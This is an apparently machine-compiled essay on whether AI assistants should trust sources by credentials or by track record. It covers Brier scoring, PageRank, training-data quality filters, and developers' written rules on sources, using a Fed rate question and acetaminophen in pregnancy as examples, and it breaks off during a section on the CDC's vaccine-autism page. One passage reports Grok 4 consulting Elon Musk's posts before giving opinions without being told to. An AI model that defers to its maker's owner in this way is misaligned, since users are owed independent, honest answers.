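# Should AI systems trust sources for their credentials or for their record of being right?

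## Credentials, track records and what it means to defer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most factual questions by passing on what people and institutions have written, which they learn in training and, in many cases, find by searching the web. These sources contradict one another, so any answer depends on how the assistant weights them, even if its developer never wrote the weighting down. One policy is to weight sources by standing, meaning their office, degree, journal or publisher. Another is to weight them by measured accuracy, meaning how often they were right when somebody could check. How far people should trust AI is a separate question.

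Suppose that in December 2026 a pregnant woman in the United States asks an AI assistant whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates in March and whether she can safely take acetaminophen (also called paracetamol and sold as Tylenol).

The first question will be answered on 17 March 2027 at 2 p.m. Eastern Time, when the Fed's rate-setting committee publishes its decision, according to Ryser's *Federal Reserve Sets 2027 FOMC Meeting Schedule*. A cut looks unlikely. The Fed raised its rate in September 2026, and in early December traders on Polymarket put the chance of a cut at the January meeting at about 2%, according to The Rio Times' *Fed January Hike Odds Jump to 63.5%* (2026). Polymarket is a prediction market, an exchange where contracts pay out if an event happens, so people can read its prices as probabilities. Under its rules, the committee's own statement is the resolution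 source for the January question, meaning the body or dataset used to decide how a forecasting question came out. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)* lists eight regular meetings a year, so anyone who states a probability before each one will have forty scored forecasts after five years.

Nothing like that exists for the second question. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to physicians asking them to consider minimising acetaminophen use in pregnancy, after President Trump linked the drug to autism. *Many women and doctors dismiss Trump's Tylenol claim* (Howard, 2026) reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists answered that acetaminophen "remains the analgesic and antipyretic of choice during pregnancy". Research since then has supported the college. HealthDay's *TikTok Flooded With Misinformation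 After FDA Linked Painkiller With Autism* (2026) mentions a major data review that found no link with neurodevelopmental disorders. But the review is evidence about the drug, and before it can be used to score the FDA or the college, someone has to judge the studies, usually another body with credentials. Trusting the official source doesn't give the woman an answer, since both sources are official.

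For newer drugs there may be no studies to judge. *Evolving knowledge of the teratogenicity of medications in human pregnancy* (2011) reviewed 172 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010 and found the risk of birth defects "undetermined" for 168 of them. For 126 there were no data. Drugs that began with an undetermined rating took 27 years on average to get a more precise one. One reason is that clinical trials exclude pregnant women on ethical grounds, which *Experiences and Perspectives of Marketing Authorisation Holders towards Medication Safety Monitoring* links to the shortage of safety data. The difference between the many claims an assistant relays and the few that will ever be tested against outcomes can be called the resolvability gap.

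### Deference

To defer is to move one's belief towards what a source says because the source says it, without checking its reasons. For an assistant, "belief" can mean the answer it gives and the confidence it states. An assistant that works through the autism studies and reaches its own view is not deferring. *Epistemic deference*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses the term slightly more broadly, to include people who have heard the reasons, found them unpersuasive, and moved their belief towards the source's anyway.

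In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Worsnip separates the mild claim that expert testimony deserves significant weight from a "strong view" on which laypeople should set their own judgement aside and believe whatever the experts say. The argument for the strong view is that laypeople who add their own reading of the evidence will mostly add error. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set all other reasons aside have no way to notice when an expert says something plainly absurd. Worsnip thinks this objection is stronger against deferring to a lone expert than against deferring to a broad consensus.

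The milder kind of deference can be illustrated with a source that affirms 80% of the true claims put to it and 20% of the false ones. Its "yes" is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so by Bayes' rule a "yes" multiplies the odds by four. Somebody who began at 50% should move to 80%. Somebody who began at 10%, or odds of one to nine, should move to four to nine, or about 31%. A source that says "yes" to true and false claims equally often multiplies the odds by one, so its answer should not change anyone's confidence in the claim, whatever its credentials.

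Everyone in this dispute would like to know that ratio for a source, but nobody can observe it directly. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They define deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own, and they prove that this preference is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate on any reasonable measure. They add that deference can be local, as when people defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Similarly, an assistant could rely heavily on bond traders for the March decision and give them no weight on acetaminophen.

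### Two kinds of evidence about a source

A credential is a mark of authority that society recognises, such as a degree, an office, a journal's name or an institution's reputation. A track record is how well a source's past claims matched what turned out to be true. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists both as evidence for a novice to consider when two experts disagree, along with the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, and signs of bias.

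Goldman analyses credentials as a condensed form of other experts' opinions. A university or medical board certifies people once they have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that its certifiers consider fundamental. So a credential is strong evidence that its holder agrees with the field, and it is evidence that the holder is right to the extent that the field is right.

Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence, but they raise a puzzle. To check whether an expert was right about a subject, a person seems to need independent knowledge of it, and someone with that knowledge hardly needs the expert. Goldman answers that a claim can be beyond a layperson at one time and obvious at another. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there can look up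 and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently has some way of knowing that others lack, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. A layperson can check a claim about the March rate decision in the same way, but mostly can't check a claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, because no single birth reveals whether it is.

Goldman concedes that novices only occasionally know the track records they would need. A juror, for example, cannot look up how two expert witnesses did in the past. He also describes how track records can support credentials. If some experts have proved themselves on checkable questions, and they train and certify others, then the trainees probably share some of their skill. The trainees' credentials are to that extent backed by the track records of the people who certified them. How much skill is passed on is an empirical question,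 and the answer may differ between obstetrics and economic forecasting.

### Scoring a forecast

It is easy to count how often a source was right when it answers yes or no. But careful sources give probabilities, and a forecaster who said 80% is neither right nor wrong when the event fails to happen. The standard tool for scoring probabilities comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a way to score rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system", that is, announcing whatever the scoring rewarded instead of what they believed.

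The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Suppose events that a forecaster calls 80% likely do happen 80% of the time. That forecaster averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on them. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the mark of somebody who claims to know nothing. (Brier's own formula adds up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles every figure. The halved version is now the usual one for yes-or-no questions.)

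Squaring the gap looks like a technicality, but it is what makes honesty pay. A proper scoring rule is one that a forecaster optimises, in expectation, by stating the probability he or she believes; *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) gives the same definition in terms of maximising a reward. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first vanishes only when q equals p. Now drop the square and score the plain gap. For a forecaster who believes 80%, the expected scores come out like this:

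| Probability stated | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If sources are scored by the absolute difference between the probability they state and what happens, a source can expect its best score by claiming certainty in whichever outcome it thinks more likely. An AI system that ranked its sources this way would favor those that overstate their confidence.

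A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 80% of the things it calls 80% likely occur. Dorst's *Being Rational and Being Wrong* illustrates the common failure, overconfidence, with people who are 80% confident in each of a set of opinions of which only 60% are true. Their Brier score on that set, where lower is better, would be 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. Although they are right more often than not, they score worse than someone who says 50% every time, who would get 0.25.

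Good calibration is not enough to make a source useful, however. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.21 on the modern scale, but would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The actual forecasts scored better, at just under 0.10, because they gave high probabilities on the wet occasions and low ones on the dry. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to a rate cut that nobody expects will score 0.0004 if it does not happen, but this shows very little skill. So a track record is informative only when compared with other sources' scores on the same questions. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which collect and score probability forecasts without any trading, make that comparison possible. So do the large tournaments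 that identified superforecasters, the participants selected for top accuracy.

### Where an AI system gives sources weight

A language model comes to give some sources more weight than others at four points, not through a stored table of weights. The first is the choice of training data. Developers run a quality filter, a program that decides which documents enter the training set. A page the filter drops has no influence on what the model learns, while a text that appears many times has a lot. If the filter favours pages that resemble journal articles and government sites, the model will have been trained on the obstetricians' guidance far more often than on a good amateur's forecasts.

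Developers next write guidelines for how the model should answer, and train it towards answers that human raters or other models score highly. If the guidelines require raters to prefer answers that cite official health bodies, the model learns to cite them, and it may also come to favour official sources on subjects that the guidelines' writers never considered.

Both of those stages are over before the user asks a question. Retrieval happens afterwards, when the system fetches documents for the model to use in its answer. The March rate question depends on retrieval because the latest inflation figures will be newer than the training data. The search system ranks pages partly by authority signals, such as links from other sites, which it treats as signs that a page is trustworthy. If a forecaster has an excellent record but few links, the forecaster's pages may never reach the model.

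Last, the model reads conflicting documents in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. These may include the FDA's letter, the college's guidance and a dozen news stories. How the model interprets them depends on its earlier training and on what the documents show about themselves. Repetition can mislead it here. Goldman proves that a second source adds no evidence if it would have been just as likely to repeat the first had the claim been false, so twelve stories that repeat one press release should not affect the answer more than the press release alone would.

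At all four points, systems today tend to give more weight to established institutions, though accuracy records could in principle be used at any of them.

### The question in dispute

Credentials and track records are both evidence of a source's reliability. The dispute is over which should take priority when they disagree or when one is missing.

Worsnip describes the underlying difficulty as a dilemma about how to define "expert". If experts are the people whom society treats as authorities, they are easy to find, but some of them will not deserve deference. Defining experts as people who are reliably right means they deserve deference almost by definition, but makes them hard to identify. Worsnip tentatively suggests treating those with the status as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. An advocate of track records could reverse the priority, using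 measured accuracy wherever a record exists and status where none does.

The two defaults would give the same answer on many questions, but they can differ. Suppose a bank's chief economist and an anonymous hobbyist have both forecast the last forty Fed meetings, with Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.15 (lower is better), and they now disagree about March. Under the reversed rule, the assistant should side with the hobbyist. Under Worsnip's rule, the answer depends on whether a gap of 0.09 over forty meetings is a strong reason to think the economist unreliable. If only six meetings were on record, it surely would not be.

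Neither the FDA nor the college has a record on acetaminophen and autism, so both policies fall back on standing if only a record on that exact question counts. But each body has issued many other warnings and reassurances about drugs, and later studies have settled some of those, so they could be scored. The two policies differ on whether a record on related questions should count for more than the standing of the body concerned.

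## How search ranking, training data and written rules favour established institutions

Suppose the hobbyist who beat the bank's chief economist over forty Fed meetings publishes every forecast on a personal website. The economist's forecasts appear on the bank's site, and newspapers quote them. Comparing both sets of forecasts with the Fed's decisions would show within an hour who had done better, but an AI assistant will probably never make that comparison. A search engine picks the pages the assistant reads, a filter picked much of the text it learned from, and its developer wrote the rules it follows on sources, all without using either forecaster's Brier score.

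### Search engines

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by how well their words matched the query, so a page could rank higher by repeating those words. In the paper that introduced Google, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) added a measure of importance called PageRank, which they based on academic citations. A link to a page counts as a vote for it, and votes from pages that have attracted many votes themselves count for more.

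PageRank has a definite solution even though each page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it. A page's PageRank is the share of time someone would spend there in the long run if they followed a random link on the current page 85% of the time and jumped to a random page on the web the other 15%. On a web of N pages, it equals 0.15/N plus 0.85 times the PageRank passed on by the pages that link to it. Each linking page divides its own PageRank equally among the pages it links to.

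Take a web of three pages. The bank and a newspaper link to each other, the hobbyist links to both, and nobody links to the hobbyist. Random jumps give each page 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the hobbyist gets nothing more. The bank also receives the newspaper's whole vote and half of the hobbyist's, which gives 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.475 + 0.025) = 0.475. The newspaper's score is the same by symmetry. Now let the newspaper add a single link to the hobbyist:

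| Page | PageRank before | PageRank after |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.475 | 0.333 |
| Newspaper | 0.475 | 0.433 |
| Hobbyist | 0.050 | 0.234 |

One link from a well-connected page more than quadruples the hobbyist's score. Forty more good forecasts would not change it unless they led somebody to link to the page. In this respect PageRank is a lot like a credential on Goldman's analysis, a condensed form of other people's opinions. But anybody with a website can raise a page's score by linking to it, even if only to mock it.

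Google still uses a descendant of PageRank as one signal among many. It also employs thousands of outside raters to judge search results by a long manual, which shows most clearly what Google considers a good source. In the September 2025 edition of this manual, the *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, Google asks raters to consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means having dealt with the topic first-hand, such as by using the product under review. Expertise means knowledge or skill. Authoritativeness means being known as a go-to source, as a government's passport office is for passports. Trust, which Google calls the most important of the four, covers whether a page is accurate, honest and safe.

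Accuracy is therefore part of the standard, but raters mostly judge it indirectly. Google tells them to look up what independent sources say about a site or author, and it treats a recommendation from a professional society as strong evidence of a good reputation. On health, finance and other subjects where bad information can do serious harm, it expects pages to agree with well-established expert consensus where one exists. It does not ask raters to check how a source's past predictions turned out. A rater who followed the manual carefully would probably rate the bank above the hobbyist, though the hobbyist might earn some credit for experience.

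Google has long said that a rater's score does not directly change the ranking of the page being rated. Engineers use the ratings to compare versions of the ranking system, and they launch changes that improve results by the manual's standard. Google also uses raters' scores, along with search logs, to train a ranking model called RankEmbed, according to Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 remedies ruling in the US antitrust case against the company. The ruling also describes FastSearch, a quicker and rougher search based on RankEmbed's signals, which Google uses to fetch pages for its Gemini models. Raters' judgments of quality can therefore influence Gemini's answers, though how much is not public.

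Audits of AI search citations give a more mixed picture than these mechanisms would suggest. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), Yang analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. About 9% went to news sources. Those citations were heavily concentrated on a small number of outlets, and few went to outlets with low credibility ratings. In *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues found that AI search favoured third-party coverage, such as reviews in established publications, over companies' own pages and social media much more strongly than ordinary Google results did.

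By contrast, Kirsten and colleagues found in *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) that the generative systems they tested tended to draw on less popular websites than Google's ordinary results did. More than half of the sources behind Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, were not among the top ten ordinary links for the same query. The systems also differed from one another. GPT-4o with a search tool relied on company sites and encyclopedias and almost never on social media.

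In at least one large audit, official bodies did not dominate AI citations even on health, where one would most expect them to. The search-analytics firm SE Ranking examined AI Overviews for about 50,000 German health queries, the *Guardian* reported in January 2026. YouTube was the most cited site, with a little over 4% of citations, ahead of every hospital, health ministry and medical association. Hospitals and doctors also publish on YouTube, so a citation count by domain can't show how many of the cited videos came from people with medical credentials. It does show that links and popularity can favour a famous platform over an authoritative institution.

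These audits count citations. They don't establish that an assistant believed the cited page over a rival, and none of them scored the cited sources against later outcomes. They support a fairly modest claim, that AI search concentrates on well-known sites for news and product questions, with large differences between systems. The hobbyist does badly either way. (Google has lately begun to show prediction-market prices in search, which is a partial exception for questions like the March rate decision.)

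### Training data

The choice of training data affects all of a model's output, including how it interprets the pages it retrieves, while retrieval affects one answer at a time.

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, much of it spam, menus and duplicated advertising. Developers need to filter this out automatically. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes the filter used for GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT's first version descended. GPT-3's developers trained a simple classifier to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl from reference collections they considered good: Wikipedia, books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The classifier then scored every page in the archive from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled the reference collections.

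The team kept pages at random, and a page's chance of being kept rose steeply with its score. A page scoring 0.9 was kept about 42% of the time, one scoring 0.5 about 2.6%, and one scoring 0 about once in 500. This filtering and the removal of duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The team also repeated the collections they liked best, training GPT-3 on all of Wikipedia more than three times but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

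The classifier measures how closely a page resembles its reference texts. It has no information about who wrote the page or whether its claims held up. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on about 910,000 articles from roughly 1,400 American high school newspapers. School papers make a good test because they cover similar subjects across the country, and census and school data describe the area each comes from. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better educated and more urban postcodes, tended to score higher.

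A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant to accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores for articles from professional news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated high or low in factual reliability. The two groups scored about the same. Prize-winning literature had no clear advantage either. The reliability ratings are one website's judgement of whole outlets, which is also a kind of reputation, so the test did not check the filter against outcomes. Still, a filter that detected accuracy even roughly should have separated the groups. This filter scored only style, and an unreliable outlet can write in the same style as a reliable one.

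Developers have since moved to other definitions of quality. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open dataset that Penedo and colleagues (2024) released with *The FineWeb Datasets*, consists of web pages chosen for their educational value. The team had the language model Llama 3 grade about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching, then trained a small classifier to imitate those grades across the whole collection. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more reduced about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion. The team aimed the grading at school-level material to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers, so in this respect at least the filter works against academic standing.

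*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) moved further from the encyclopedia. It tried several reference piles and compared the resulting models. The best pile combined examples of instructions with good answers and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It beat a pile modelled on GPT-3's by several points on the paper's benchmarks. Most of the forum's writers are anonymous, so this filter favours clear explanations regardless of who wrote them.

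*Nemotron-CC* (2024), from a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, combined the scores of several such classifiers and used a language model to rewrite lower-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia. A model trained on this data can therefore encounter a claim from an obscure forum written like an encyclopedia entry, which weakens any connection between polished writing and institutional sources.

All of these teams judged a filter by training models on its output and testing them, with many of the tests using exam-style multiple-choice questions. In the FineWeb-Edu team's comparison, the score on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, rose from 33% to 37% with the filtered text. This is some evidence that the selected text contains more correct information, or at least more of the kind that exams test. Such tests reward accuracy indirectly, but they score the dataset as a whole,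 against answer keys that reflect what textbooks accept. An author who was right when the textbooks were wrong therefore gets no credit, and none of these filters keeps a record of a source's past claims.

There is good evidence that the text a filter keeps affects what a model knows, but not that keeping more of an institution's text makes the model trust that institution. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a large open model, rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to over 55% on questions with around ten thousand. When they retrained a smaller model with some of the relevant documents removed, it did worse on those questions.

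A model can know what an institution says without believing it. A model that has read a great deal of Greek mythology can describe Zeus in detail without asserting that he throws the lightning. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of pages of FDA guidance may be very good at reporting the FDA's position, but only tests of its behaviour can show whether it adopts that position against a well-argued objection. The filters described here also score pages by their text, not by their publisher, so they favour an official body only to the extent that its writing has the qualities they score highly. A dry table of drug recalls may score worse than a lively blog post.

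Restrictions on AI crawlers can reduce established institutions' share of training data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year many websites had changed their settings to keep these crawlers out. The restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, a popular cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, but more than a quarter of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites, including news publishers. Developers who respect these settings and don't buy licences lose some of the most established sources first.

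### Written rules

After this first stage of training, developers try to shape how the model behaves, and several publish the rules they want it to follow. Readers can learn what a company wants from these rules instead of guessing it from a classifier.

In the October 2025 edition of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where a topic had several sides, the assistant was to give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

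That phrase combines two standards, wide acceptance and good evidence, and the rule did not say which takes priority when a view meets only one. It also did not define "reliable". A reader who favours track records could apply the word to the hobbyist, who has the better Brier score, while a human rater with ten minutes for the task would more likely apply it to the bank. OpenAI favoured credentials more plainly in the same edition's section on medical, legal and financial questions, where it told the assistant to inform users but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals.

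OpenAI has revised its Model Spec twice since August 2026. The August revision clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The larger revision, on 29 October, reorganised the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these is honesty and transparency, now explained as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

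The model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the other additions, which cover context and memory, human oversight, side effects and social norms. These changes affect whether the model slants an answer to please the user, not how it chooses between an official source and an accurate one. A model can be objective in OpenAI's sense and still judge a source's reliability by its standing.

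In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where that puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". The clause was still there in June 2026. Anthropic also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and it counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

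So under these rules Claude may side with the obstetricians against the FDA's letter on acetaminophen, or in principle disagree with both. Claude is supposed to base any departure from an official position on evidence and reasoning about the claim itself, which is different from following track records. A source's record of being right would be one kind of evidence, but Anthropic does not single it out. Anthropic also proposes no way of scoring whether Claude's confidence is calibrated when it disagrees with an official body.

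Other parts of the constitution encourage caution. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, so Anthropic asks it to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own. The constitution also allows for more specific guidelines, which may include advice on how to weight search results "with differing levels of reliability". Anthropic says it may publish some of these guidelines and use others mainly in training, so outsiders might never see the rule that matters most for the hobbyist's website.

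Anthropic provides some support for the worry that a rule about health sources could affect how a model handles other subjects. It reports that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. It gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, which might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether a rule on citing health agencies would have similarly broad effects.

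Models do not always follow their developers' written rules. OpenAI tested its models against its own Spec and found that the later GPT-5 models, which it has since replaced, clustered in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. It also says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision. *SpecEval* (2025) used automated tests to check 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behaviour, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. Both figures average over many kinds of rule, from tone to safety, so a model could score well overall and still handle sources badly.

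xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone furthest in telling a model to distrust institutions. In May 2025 it began to publish the system prompts for its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. One early version, for Grok's replies on the social network X, told it to be extremely sceptical and to "not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A version from July 2025 told Grok to look for sources representing all parties on current events and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

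These instructions lower the weight of one group of sources without specifying which sources should gain it. They don't require checking whether a given newspaper has been right more often than a given account on X, and "mainstream" is as much a judgement of standing as "official" is. Musk was one source that gained weight. In July 2025 users found that the newly released Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on controversial subjects such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, sometimes searched X for his posts before it replied. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction in the prompt to do this. His best guess was that Grok took Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI then added an instruction that Grok's answers should come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs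 of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

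## The case for deferring to credentials and institutions

An assistant that distrusts institutions still has to rely on somebody. Grok, for example, relied partly on Elon Musk for a while. Defenders of credentials see this as a general problem, because they think people who turn away from established institutions usually end up with sources that fewer people have checked. They claim that a degree, an office or a journal's name carries information about reliability that an outsider could not gather alone, but not that a degree makes anybody right.

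### What an outsider can judge

A novice who cannot check what two rival experts say can still watch how they argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority. He warns that it is easy to confuse with polish, since a well-coached witness can also reply quickly and smoothly.

A novice can also count how many other experts take each side, look up credentials, check for interests and biases, and look for a track record. Goldman illustrates the check for interests with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. An assistant can often find out who funded a study, so this evidence is relatively easy to use.

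A defender of institutions can accept that a track record, where one exists, may be the best evidence. Without one, a novice can rely only on what other experts think of the claim or the person making it.

Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) is more optimistic about novices, arguing that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can work out whom to believe about global warming. She starts by ranking people's expertise from lowest to highest: laypeople, people with science degrees, scientists from other fields, scientists with doctorates in the relevant field, those who publish in it regularly, those whose work their colleagues cite heavily, and the field's leaders and major prizewinners.

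Her other criteria are mostly about conduct. Signs of dishonesty include fabricated data, undisclosed or obvious conflicts of interest, and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review, refusing to share data without a good reason, and repeating a claim without answering the people who refuted it. Her example of the last is someone who denies that there are any transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist list the fossils that connect four-legged land mammals to modern whales, and repeats the denial. Her last criterion is consensus. She says laypeople should suspend judgement until trustworthy experts converge, and then accept their conclusion even if a handful dissent.

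This is a lot to ask of someone with a high school education, who may not know how to find a review of the literature or recognise plagiarism. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes a more basic objection, that novices who try to settle disputes between experts won't reliably end up with better justified judgements. An AI assistant can read a hundred reviews while Anderson's layperson looks for one. But in applying Anderson's criteria, it could easily give too much weight to citations and prizes, which are easy to count, and too little to whether a scientist has dodged an objection, which it can only notice by following the argument.

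### Why institutions might deserve the trust

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that science is reliable mainly because of organised criticism. Scientists submit their claims to colleagues who are trained to find faults and can advance their careers by finding them. The claims that survive become the consensus. Oreskes thinks this works best when the critics are diverse, because people with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same mistakes. One of her examples is the nineteenth-century theory that higher education would damage women's fertility. The Harvard physician Edward Clarke promoted it on little evidence, and one of its most effective critics was a female physician, Mary Putnam Jacobi.

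On this view, a credential shows that its holder has faced some of that criticism. Medical schools select their students, teach them for years and fail some of them. How well a source's standing predicts its accuracy is an empirical question, but someone who has finished medical school is very likely to have learned some medicine.

Credentials are also hard to fake. Diploma mills sell bogus degrees, but an assistant can look up a doctor's licence in a public register. A forecasting record on an anonymous website is easier to fake. Someone could open 1,024 accounts and post a different combination of yes-or-no forecasts on the same ten events from each. One account would get all ten right, and its owner could delete the rest.

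Institutions keep records of their mistakes, and people can hold them to account. The *Lancet*, one of the most prestigious medical journals, published the 1998 study that started the scare about vaccines and autism. Later research refuted it, and the journal retracted it over falsified data, as Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026) recounts. The UK's medical regulator struck the lead author, Andrew Wakefield, off the medical register. An anonymous blogger who published the same thing could have deleted it and started again under another name.

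The case also shows weaknesses in institutions. The journal took twelve years to retract the paper, and Brian Deer, a journalist without medical credentials, did much of the work of exposing the fraud. In 1999, an assistant that relied on credentials would have needed to notice that most other doctors were unconvinced by a paper that a doctor had published in a leading journal.

Defenders can add that an assistant needs institutions because they make claims about millions of things that nobody will ever score for accuracy. They can also argue that a company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people will face accusations of favouritism whatever it does. If the assistant follows medical colleges on medicine and statistical agencies on unemployment, the company can answer that it didn't choose these authorities and can't easily change them. If the company computed its own reliability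 scores, it would have to choose which claims to score and defend every low score it gave a newspaper or a politician.

### When experts repeat one another

Much of this argument rests on agreement among experts, but experts can repeat one another. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence to the guru's word, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

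Suppose five experts all affirm a claim that an assistant initially considers 50% likely. Working alone, each would affirm 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, like the source in the earlier example, so one expert's "yes" multiplies the odds by four. If all five work independently, the odds that the claim is true rise to 4⁵, or 1,024 to one. If the other four always copy the first, the odds are four to one.

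Real experts usually fall somewhere between working independently and copying one another. Suppose each of the other four copies the first expert half the time and otherwise works alone, with 80% accuracy. If the first says "yes", each of the others also says "yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Each extra "yes" then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

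| How the other four experts reach their view | Odds after five say "yes" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| They always copy the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| They copy the first half the time | about 20 to 1 | 95% |
| They work independently | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

Five experts who copy half the time provide only slightly more evidence than two independent ones, whose agreement would give odds of 16 to one. A small independent group can outweigh a larger group that copies. If five copyists, who together count as one expert, say "yes" and two independent experts of the same quality say "no", the odds are 4 × ¼ × ¼, or one to four, and the assistant should give the claim a 20% probability.

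Experts can read each other's work and still count as partly independent. In Goldman's account, a second scientist adds evidence by running a separate experiment or by checking the first scientist's reasoning and finding no flaws. This kind of checking is close to what Oreskes means by organised criticism. So a consensus deserves a lot of weight if its members have seriously tried to refute it, and much less if most of them learned it from the same textbook. An assistant that finds the same advice on ten health websites usually can't tell which of these happened.

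A shared bias is harder to detect than copying. Goldman notes that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, in which case every expert a novice consults will confirm the exaggeration.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

An institution can also change its position without new evidence. Until 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its web page about autism and vaccines that studies had shown no link between them. That day, it changed the page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The new version cited no new research, according to the Associated Press' *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don’t cause autism* (2025). CBS News reported that political appointees had made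 the change without input from the relevant CDC staff.

The CDC belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine sceptic, has led since 2025. A department spokesman told CBS News that studies had not definitively ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, and that health agencies had ignored research on possible biological mechanisms. No study can rule out a tiny effect of vaccines on autism or any other condition. But large studies have shown that any effect on autism is too small or too rare to detect among very many children.

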